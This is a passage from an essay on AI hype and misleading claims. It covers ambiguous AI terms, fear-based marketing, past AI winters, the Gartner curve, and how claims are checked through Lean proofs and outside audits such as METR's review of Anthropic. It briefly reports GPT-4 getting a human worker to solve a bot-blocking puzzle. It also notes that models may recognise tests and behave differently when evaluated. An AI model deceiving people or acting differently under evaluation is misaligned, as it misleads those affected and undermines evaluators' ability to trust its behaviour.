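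The cases also cover a narrow range of claims. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC still pursues false statements about AI but has cut back on cases about what AI products can do. The Rytr case fits this description. Rytr sold a tool that wrote detailed customer reviews with invented facts, and in 2024 the FTC acted against it for supplying the means to deceive, without accusing it of lying about the tool. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, voted against the action, and the trade site Everything-PR reports that the agency set the order aside in December 2025. Enforcement against false statements has continued, with more than a dozen AI-washing cases begun in 2025 by Fleischaker's count.

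None of the firms in the table builds leading AI models, and all of them made claims about the present. Fleischaker advises companies that statements about plans may carry a different legal risk from statements about what a product does now. A firm needs evidence to say that its software finds tumours, but a claim that AI will cure cancer is a prediction. Agencies have little power over many of the claims that worry or excite the public most.

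### Words with two meanings

A company can also mislead people without saying anything clearly false. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) examine words that have both an everyday meaning and a narrow technical one. A word with several related meanings is polysemous, and they call the polysemy strategic when speakers benefit from the ambiguity. They coin the word "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting", for using a technical term that evokes its everyday meaning while keeping the option to fall back on the technical one.

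"Agent" is one of their examples. In ordinary life, an agent forms intentions and can be blamed for its actions. In AI, an agent is often a program that generates text, uses software tools, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Google's description of its AI agents mentions reasoning, planning, memory and some autonomy, which will suggest the everyday meaning to most customers. "Hallucination" means a false output, but the word suggests a person who normally sees the world accurately. "Alignment" suggests moral agreement between AI and humanity, but developers often measure something much narrower, such as how well a model's answers match the preferences of the people who rated them.

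Researchers also describe AI in everyday words that readers can misread. The title of the paper that popularised "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, says that the method "elicits reasoning", but the paper left open whether the model was really reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues argue that such misreadings are so predictable that the speakers are responsible for them, and that a footnote disclaiming the everyday sense doesn't excuse them. They don't claim that the speakers mean to deceive. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested calling them something like G0034 and then seeing whether anyone still believed that those parts understood.

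Such words help researchers look original, companies stand out and journalists write headlines. LaCroix and colleagues also cite a study that found people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, and concluded that companies might benefit from marketing to them.

Their argument is philosophical. Unlike experiments on human-like descriptions of AI, it doesn't test how readers understand the words. They accept that "agent" has a long technical history. Their case is also weaker where a word's everyday meaning has become a fair description, since a program that works on a task for hours and decides its own next steps does much of what people expect of an agent. It is stronger for "alignment", because a customer who takes the word at face value may think someone has solved a moral problem when they have only improved a score.

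### Warnings as advertising

LaCroix and colleagues think that the same vocabulary feeds both excitement and panic, and that either one helps to raise money. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined a related term, "criti-hype", which *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) defines as criticism of a technology that both needs and feeds the hype about it. The paper's example is software that supposedly reads people's emotions. Early drafts of the EU's AI law focused on mass emotional manipulation, which assumes that the software is powerful. Campaigners shifted attention to the harm it was actually doing to people.

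Vinsel's word describes critics who believe a company's boasts and object only to the consequences. Others have since accused the companies themselves of exploiting fear. In *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, Olson (2026) calls fear the ultimate sales pitch and argues that it has worked brilliantly for technology leaders. Quanta Magazine (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's training and failures. The card described how the model had got a human worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, but left out the testers' prompts and interventions that had helped it. Well-known writers repeated the story, which made GPT-4 sound cleverer and more sinister than the full account would have.

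An alarming claim can sell a product. Cox Media Group advertised a service that supposedly recorded people's conversations. The service did not exist, and the idea would have horrified most of the people it claimed to record, but Cox advertised it because it expected small businesses to pay for it.

Critics disagree about what else the companies hope to gain. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares them with American cigarette makers, whose executives met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence on smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also thinks that talk of danger helps companies avoid regulation. But the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's warnings are meant to bring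 in complex regulation that Anthropic can afford to comply with and a ten-person start-up can't. Each account may be right about some company at some time. Together, though, they can explain a company's warnings whether it wants more regulation or less, so neither preference could count as evidence that the warnings aren't strategic.

The main reply to the view that AI warnings are marketing is that many come from people with no AI product to sell, or from staff who criticise their own employer. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists several. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic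 and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly backed him and said that the company had no concrete plan for controlling AI systems far more capable than people.

People who resign can gain too, through attention, book sales or a job at a campaign group. They may also be sincere but wrong, since safety teams probably attract people who were already worried. A large audience does not make a warning more likely to be true. Coxon's post drew over 100 million views, while Leike's, which Lichtenberg calls nearly identical, drew 6.1 million.

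A warning is good evidence of danger if the speaker would probably have kept quiet otherwise. That is easier to believe of someone who gives up a salary to speak than of a chief executive who is raising money. It is also easier to believe of someone who gave the warning before there was a product. Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, and helped to found OpenAI the following year.

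The most useful evidence would be what executives say in private. Internal documents that came out in court showed that tobacco companies had publicly expressed doubts their own scientists didn't share. If leaked memos or anonymous staff surveys showed that AI executives privately thought the dangers were remote, the advertising theory would be largely right. If the executives were at least as worried in private as in public, the theory would be wrong about their motives. Lichtenberg describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter suggests sincerity, because signatories who own shares could lose money if development slowed. But they signed it publicly, and a slowdown that applied to everyone might also protect the companies already ahead.

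A company's willingness to lose money is weaker evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was not making its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available because of the model's abilities. Anthropic gave up sales, but it also got a great deal of publicity. To judge the motive, an outsider would need to know what the company expected to lose and gain.

### Job forecasts and the "crisis of trust"

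Executives have described job losses more precisely than any other danger of AI. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. People have often left out "entry-level" when repeating this. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, for example, gives the figure as 50% of white-collar jobs, a much bolder claim. According to a Fortune headline, the head of Microsoft's AI division said in early 2026 that AI would automate all white-collar work within 18 months, which would be by the summer of 2027.

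Ma reports that Amodei has softened his forecasts and now calls AI a multiplier of output instead of a destroyer of jobs, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has changed his message in a similar way. Both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. The timing is a problem for both sides of the argument about advertising. If fear were the best way to sell AI, executives would be unlikely to drop it just before their biggest sale. But if they changed their forecasts to suit the share sale, they may have shaped the earlier ones to suit some other interest. They may also have changed their minds as evidence came in.

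Some people in the industry blame the warnings for the public's negative view of AI. The investor Gavin Baker accused Amodei of turning the public against AI with his statements (Fortune, 2026). In April 2026 Fortune quoted OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, as saying that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. The same month, a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home. In *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, Tangermann (2026) also faults the industry for "fearmongering" and notes that only 5% of Americans in Pew's 2026 survey expected AI to create more jobs than it destroys.

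The surveys don't show that executives' forecasts caused the public to expect job losses. In 2024, before Amodei made his forecast, nearly two-thirds of Americans already expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, and Pew has recorded a rise of only 7 points since. Forecasts made since then could explain at most that rise, and over the same two years people also read about layoffs and tried chatbots themselves. Earlier forecasts may have contributed to the 2024 level, but no survey can separate their effect from that of films, news stories and common sense. Experiments are better suited to the question, though they usually measure opinions only minutes after exposure.

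Amodei gave his own answer on August 15, 2026, in a post on X quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). He agreed that the public had a negative view of AI, but didn't think that he or any other AI leader had caused most of it by warning of risks. "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust," he wrote. He thought ordinary people had suspected for decades that companies, governments and the technology industry were looking for new ways to cheat them. He said a glitzy marketing campaign wouldn't change that, because most people now found the promise that AI would cure cancer deceptive, but "actually curing cancer" would. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered on their big promises.

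This explanation clears Amodei of most of the blame, so he has an obvious interest in it, but part of it fits the polls. Few Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly even in 2023, two years before his jobs forecast. General distrust can't be the only cause, though, because Americans trust independent experts on AI far more than they trust AI companies. It also doesn't easily explain why young adults have turned against AI while older ones have become less worried.

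If executives' forecasts were a main cause of the worry about jobs, that worry should ease now that they are talking about AI more cheerfully. Gallup last asked about jobs in May 2026 and Pew in June, so their next surveys could offer a rough test, unless a wave of layoffs hides the effect.

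## Cycles of high and low expectations

AI researchers made large promises long before today's AI companies existed. As LaCroix and colleagues point out, John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to attract attention and money for a summer workshop. Funders have since lost patience with AI twice, in the 1970s and the late 1980s, and people in the field call the periods of reduced funding that followed "AI winters". People who expect a third winter will discount what companies say now. Whether they are right to do so depends on why the earlier promises failed and how similar the present is to the past.

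### How a promise becomes an obligation

Sociologists of expectations study the effects of promises about new technologies, whether or not the promises come true. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) discuss the field in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that expectations matter most before there is a product, when nobody can show that a technology is useful but investors must keep funding it.

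In the 1990s, Harro van Lente described how a promise turns into a requirement. A researcher promises that a new technique will do something valuable, and funders and colleagues who believe her put money and careers into it. She then has to work towards what she promised, even if something else turns out to be more interesting, and rival groups have to join in or explain why they haven't. If the results fall short, the funders leave, and others in the field find it harder to raise money too. Van Lente's review *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* summarises the main results of research on expectations.

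High expectations don't always end in disappointment. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would double every year, which he later revised to every two years. Chip makers came to treat his forecast as a timetable, and for decades they kept to it. But disappointment is common. The Expectations Network's *About the network* describes early hype as often vastly out of proportion to what follows. Nik Brown writes that life science researchers seem constantly buffeted between hype and disappointment, though he admits this picture may itself be exaggerated.

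### The perceptron, 1958

The perceptron, a machine that learned to sort images, went through each of van Lente's steps. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed it at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. Light sensors fed a layer of units through random connections, and each unit belonged to one of two groups. The output was "square" if the first group sent the stronger total signal and "circle" if the second did. During training, an experimenter forced the correct output, and the units active at that moment grew stronger. A new square would usually activate many of the same units as earlier squares, so the machine would tend to classify it correctly. For a machine with 100 units in each group, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, Rosenblatt calculated an 85% chance of sorting a new shape correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

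Rosenblatt (1958) promised far more than this in the laboratory's magazine. He said the world was about to see the birth of a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". Later in the article, he reported that the version he had described so far couldn't form meaningful classes by itself and ended up giving the same answer to everything.

In July 1958, the Office of Naval Research presented the perceptron, which it had supported since 1957, to the press in Washington. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reconstructs the event from press cuttings and interviews. The perceptron, simulated on a $2 million computer, correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right 97 times out of 100. It classified images by how much they overlapped on its sensors, so it couldn't have told squares from triangles of similar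 size if both had appeared on either side at random. The *New York Times* nevertheless reported that the Navy expected a computer able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The *New Yorker* called it the first serious rival to the human brain, and a newspaper in Tulsa, Oklahoma, mentioned Frankenstein's monster. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes a second *Times* headline from that week, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

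Both the Office of Naval Research (ONR) and Rosenblatt gained from the publicity. Marshall Yovits, who ran the funding at ONR, told Olazaran that a government body has to publicise its work to keep public support. Rosenblatt complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but his project had attracted allies, and by one estimate as many as a hundred groups were soon experimenting with perceptrons.

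Rosenblatt's funding shrank over the next decade. The largest American funder of AI was the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which could give a project hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, while ONR could offer about $40,000 or $50,000. Marvin Denicoff, an ONR official, said that Rosenblatt never attracted the larger sums because he wasn't offering big practical results. The 1970 defence budget then limited military research money to work with a direct military use. After Rosenblatt died in 1971, a colleague recalled at a tribute that grants once worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year had "melted like summer snow".

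Many short histories blame the collapse on Rosenblatt's exaggerations. Olazaran thinks this leaves out a lot. Rosenblatt often acknowledged his machine's limits, and American science funding stopped growing quickly around 1965. Rivals who wanted to build intelligence from symbols and rules were also competing with him for the same money. Two of them, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, proved in a 1969 book that the simplest perceptrons, which had a single trainable layer, couldn't do certain tasks. Readers took the proof to apply to all perceptrons. But two of the main research groups had given up on perceptrons before the book came out.

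Exaggeration didn't always cost researchers money, either. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Olazaran thinks the article, including its wild claims, helped the robot project it described win funding. So although the perceptron story fits the sociologists' sequence, it is poor evidence that hype alone brings a field down. Rosenblatt may have lost his funding mainly because ARPA had already backed a rival approach.

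His long-range predictions proved more accurate than his critics'. In the 1980s researchers revived neural networks, the family of systems that includes the perceptron, and today's chatbots are neural networks. Software now recognises faces and translates speech, as he predicted. People who believed the newspapers in 1958 expected too much too soon, but it was also wrong to conclude in 1970 that the approach was a dead end.

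### The Lighthill report, 1973

Britain cut funding for AI research after an official review. The Science Research Council, which was receiving more and more applications for AI research, asked the Cambridge mathematician Sir James Lighthill for a general view of the field. His report, finished in 1972 and published in 1973, has a chapter headed "Past Disappointments". The unmet promises he had in mind came from scientists as well as newspapers. Some scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

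According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), Lighthill found real gains in factory automation and in the use of computers in psychology and neurology, but he was far more dismissive of "pure" AI research. One of his objections was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step, it faces a thousand sequences after three steps and ten billion after ten, so faster computers barely help unless the program knows which options to ignore. He praised one program, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which followed English instructions about a small world of toy blocks, but added that "one swallow does not make a summer".

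Histories of AI often treat the Lighthill report as a major cause of the AI winter in Britain. Agar (2020) went through Lighthill's papers for *What is science for?* and found that the Science Research Council had steered this apparently independent review at the start. Lighthill had also believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he was likely to mark down a field whose main results were demonstrations. He spent 39 working days on the review, and Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, complained for years that he had been unqualified and hasty. Michie's group had also annoyed Edinburgh departments with heavy teaching loads, because it attracted much publicity and did little teaching.

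An official judgment that a field has disappointed can therefore reflect who asked for it as well as the evidence. Lighthill was right about the combinatorial explosion, which most methods of his day could not handle. But official opinion soon changed. Roger Needham, a computer scientist who had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a 1982 report recommending a "significant upgrading" of AI staff and facilities at Edinburgh.

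### Expert systems in the 1980s

By 1982 AI was fashionable again because of expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from human specialists. The best-known was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote to check and complete customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation computers. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* puts the company's savings at about $40 million a year by 1986.

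The larger promise was that the same method would work almost anywhere. In 1981 Japan's government announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build computers that could reason and converse. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had co-founded two expert-system companies, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan might take the lead. Other governments responded by funding their own research. According to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002), DARPA (formerly ARPA) spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993. Britain started the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million. Russell and Norvig estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

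Then companies found that the rules were expensive to collect, hard to keep up to date, and useless in cases their writers hadn't foreseen. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could run the same programs for less, and DARPA cut its spending on AI. At a 1984 conference panel called "The Dark Ages of AI", Drew McDermott, the critic of grandly named programs, had described how disappointed funders might bring on an "AI winter".

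XCON did what its makers said, but expert systems in general did not live up to the claims made for them. A manager in 1985 had little to judge those claims by except a few well-publicised successes.

### The Gartner hype cycle

Since 1995, Gartner, an American research and consulting firm, has drawn this kind of history as a single curve called the hype cycle. A rush of publicity carries a new technology to a "peak of inflated expectations". The technology then falls into a "trough of disillusionment", climbs a "slope of enlightenment" as people learn what it is good for, and ends on a "plateau of productivity". Gartner tells clients that its hype cycles will help them know what to invest in, and when.

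Gartner's analysts decide where each technology goes on the curve and estimate how many years it will take to reach the plateau. The vertical axis shows expectations but has no unit, so outsiders can't measure a technology's height to check its placement. Predictions from the curve are also hard to refute, because if a technology never recovers, analysts can leave it in the trough for another year or drop it from the next chart.

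Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's technology databases and found that the evidence didn't match Gartner's reports. They suggest keeping the idea of peaks, disappointments and recoveries, but identifying them within older models of how a technology spreads, without assuming that every technology passes through all three. Van Lente and two colleagues compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors in *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), and similarly concluded that patterns of hype vary a lot.

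Two rougher counts give similar results. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany counted more than 200 technologies in Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies and found that over 50 of them appeared in only one year. In August 2024 *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole sequence, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never rise again. The curve probably looks convincing because people remember the technologies that recovered, such as online shopping.

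### Whether the present wave fits

The current wave partly resembles earlier ones. Executives forecast human-level machines within a few years, as Lighthill's correspondents did, and investors are funding products whose profits are mostly still to come. The press played a smaller part at the start of this wave than it did in 1958. Corvinus University of Budapest's *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future* (2026) describes leading US newspapers as mostly restrained in tone in the year before generative AI broke through.

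In August 2025, the cycle seemed to be following its usual pattern, with expectations falling. Gartner moved generative AI into the trough of disillusionment. OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found less impressive than they had expected, and the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in the *New Yorker*, "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?"

Scores on two AI tests then rose sharply within little more than a year. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, in March 2026, when leading models scored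 under 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

These scores refute the claim that progress had stalled, but not the complaint that many businesses had earned little from AI by 2025. An agent that fails on 59% of freelance jobs still can't replace most freelancers. But a reader who learned the 2.5% figure in October 2025 and still relied on it thirteen months later was badly wrong. At present, sceptical claims about what AI can't do go out of date faster than promises about what it will do.

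There was no comparable progress before the earlier AI winters. Perceptrons couldn't do harder tasks in the 1960s, and expert systems became harder to maintain as people wrote more rules for them. A third winter could still come if spending or promises grew faster than even the current progress. Promises would be the more likely cause, because companies can plausibly claim more for their next model when the current one is more capable.

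Gartner's curve also has a single line for expectations, which rises with enthusiasm and falls with disappointment. It therefore can't show people becoming less enthusiastic about AI while believing more in its power. Opinion polls show that Americans have become less hopeful about AI and now expect it to take more jobs, so calling their attitude disillusionment would mistake fear of AI for doubt about what it can do.

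### Financial bubbles and false claims

People easily confuse bubbles with false technical claims, but either can occur without the other. In a bubble, investors pay far more for shares than the companies' later profits justify. This can happen even when the machines can do everything people said they could.

Suppose investors value an AI company at $1 trillion because they expect its accounting software to earn $50 billion a year. The software works as promised, but four rivals start selling software just as good, competition drives the price down, and the company earns only $5 billion. At the same ratio of price to profit, it is now worth $100 billion, so the investors have lost 90% of their money even though the claims about the software were true. Something like this happened to internet companies. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq share index, which is full of technology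 companies, lost nearly four-fifths of its value, yet most of what people had said about shopping and reading news online came true. In contrast, the shopping app Nate made a false claim about automation, and its founder allegedly deceived investors, but there was no bubble.

A fall in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence about what AI can do, though many people would probably read it as proof that the technology had been hype all along. The fall could still make some forecasts fail, even if they were reasonable under the old budgets, because training new models takes a lot of money and investors might stop supplying it.

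### Whether old disappointments lower belief now

People who have heard failed promises about AI may believe new ones less, but no published survey appears to have tested this. Pollsters ask whether people trust AI or expect it to do good, but they don't ask which earlier forecasts people remember or compare people who remember failures with those who don't.

Few members of the public could remember the AI winters, which disappointed funders and researchers instead. Someone who was 18 when the market for AI computers collapsed in 1987 is 57 now, and she probably didn't notice unless she worked in computing. If the public discounts AI claims because of past experience, that experience is more likely to involve self-driving cars, social media or a chatbot's wrong answers.

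The closest good evidence comes from weather warnings. In *False alarms and missed events* (2015), Joseph Ripberger and colleagues combined a survey of Americans with records of tornado warnings where they lived. People in places with more false alarms and missed tornadoes thought the warnings were less accurate, and those who thought so trusted the weather service less. Tornado warnings are much easier to judge than predictions about AI, though, because people find out within an hour or so whether the forecaster was right. When an executive says that AI will take half of entry-level office jobs within five years, most listeners will have forgotten the date, and perhaps who said it, by then.

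An inexpensive experiment could help show whether failed AI forecasts make people doubt other claims about AI. Researchers could show half of a random sample an accurate account of a failed forecast, show the other half an accurate account of one that came true, and then ask everyone how likely they think several current claims are. If the first group doubted every claim more than the second did, no matter who made it or how strong the evidence was, people would be judging the claims by the reputation of AI as a whole.

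## How claims about AI are checked

A forecast about AI's effect on jobs can take years to check, but many other claims about AI, such as that a model proved a theorem, are already true or false when a company makes them. Few people check such claims themselves, so how much they should believe depends on what kind of check someone else made and how much of it outsiders could repeat.

The table lists five kinds of check, from strongest to weakest.

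| Check | What outsiders get | What they still have to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A proof that a computer program verifies | A file that anyone can check again | That the formal statement matches the claim in the announcement |
| A test by an independent body | A score from someone other than the seller | That the test measures the right ability |
| An audit with access to internal data | An expert's conclusion and some of the evidence | The evidence that the company withheld |
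| The company's own report | The results the company chose to publish | Its choice of results, and its accuracy |
| A demonstration | One success, or a few | How often the product fails |

Mathematical proof is the strongest check, but it covers the fewest claims. For example, nobody can prove that a chatbot's medical advice is safe the way a mathematician can prove a theorem about numbers.

### The Erdős problems, October 2025

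The mathematician Paul Erdős left thousands of unsolved problems when he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, started a website in 2023 that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The mathematician Mark Sellke had written more carefully that the ten were "listed as open".

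Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a paper solving the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, commented "this is embarrassing" (Ha, 2025, *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math*). The Decoder weakened Bloom's correction by quoting him as saying "misinterpretation", which sounds more like an innocent mistake.

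Mathematicians could check Weil's claim by reading the papers GPT-5 had found. Everyone else had to rely on Bloom's word, but they had good reason to trust him because he kept the list and admitted it had gaps.

Some of the commentary then erred in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet", and took the episode as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was getting less clear. But finding an old paper that the keeper of the list has missed is useful, and the blunder was poor evidence of what the next model could do. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that by January 4, 2026, less than three months after the October blunder, two enthusiasts in their early twenties had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve an Erdős problem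 for which nobody could find an earlier solution. They were Kevin Barreto and Liam Price. The article also reports that in May an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous Erdős conjecture from 1946 about distances between points.

Barreto had made a mistake like Weil's days before his success. On Christmas morning he announced what he believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by AI, and a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. A proof can be correct without being new. A team led by Google DeepMind made this distinction the following January, when it reported four new solutions and nine forgotten old ones.

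### Proofs that a computer can check

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a two-by-two grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large grid quickly, but the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

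Lean is a proof checker. An author, human or AI, writes the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean's formal language. A small core program then tests whether each step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from earlier steps and a few basic assumptions called axioms, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The author's motives and reputation no longer matter for that part of the claim, because the check is the same whoever wrote the proof. Anyone with a computer can download the file and repeat the check.

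Computer-checked proofs still need some human judgement. Somebody has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the announced one, because a slip in a definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one. Readers also have to look at the axioms. The description of Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean*, a public collection of Lean files, presents it as a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP, perhaps the most famous problem in computer science. The proof adds two axioms, described as classical results with published proofs. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from those axioms but not that the axioms are true or correctly written down. Computer scientists haven't accepted the problem as solved. In June 2026, Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* still discussed whether an AI-generated proof might be near.

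A Lean proof also doesn't show who had an idea first. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results, with 249 pages of formal proof. Vidmar (2026) reports in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* that two mathematicians recognised their own arguments, uncited, in the proofs.

In May, nine leading mathematicians commented on the correctness of OpenAI's Erdős proof. By August, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, readers could rely on certificates, which required far fewer resources to produce once the method was in place. Specialists now rely on them too. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an AI proof that went beyond a theorem he had proved in 2016. He presumed it was correct, partly because there was "supposedly a Lean formalization", and said he would need time to digest it.

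Mathematicians ridiculed the October 2025 claim, whereas the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". The certificate was one reason for the different reactions. In addition, mathematicians had seen a year of genuine AI results by November 2026, and two rival companies had announced the same theorem on the same day. Most members of the public couldn't judge either claim. A programmer with no training in complexity theory could run Lean to check that the proof was valid, but would still have to ask someone else what it proved and why it mattered.

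### Tests by outsiders

Most claims about AI products concern how often something works, so the best check is usually a test by someone with no stake in the result. The FTC, for instance, found that Workado's detector of AI-written text was little more accurate than a coin toss. In May 2026 the US government announced that it would evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). Such tests inform the public only if somebody publishes the results.

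Chance affects a test score as it does an opinion poll. If a model answers 160 out of 200 questions correctly, its score is 80%, but its true success rate on questions of that kind could easily be from about 75% to 85%. If a company advertises a two-point lead over a rival on a test of this size, the lead is very weak evidence that its model is better.

The tester's choices also affect the results, as the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores illustrates. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

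### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Some claims concern things that only a company can see, such as how much AI is speeding up its own research. This matters because a firm whose models help to build better models could move faster than regulators can follow. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent over eleven weeks in 2026 investigating this at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR devoted the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. As Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains, it did not get to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could also refuse particular requests.

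METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence is public. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR analysed the same scores in other ways, it got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

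METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can follow the argument about the index, which by itself is compatible with almost no speed-up, but they have to trust METR about everything else. METR acknowledged that readers were relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

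Even so, an audit like this is worth much more than a company's word. METR controlled its own conclusions and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether any findings depended on it. Readers can therefore tell when evidence exists but has been withheld.

Outside reviewers don't always get such terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a shorter METR review published in October, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto and made no redactions. But a veto is more worrying than a redaction, because readers can't learn from a review that never comes out. If a company blocked every critical review, all the published ones would be favourable.

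### When a company understates

Companies can also mislead people by claiming too little. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research substantially, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

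In November METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A speed-up of 1.97 is slightly less than 2, but most people would round it to 2.

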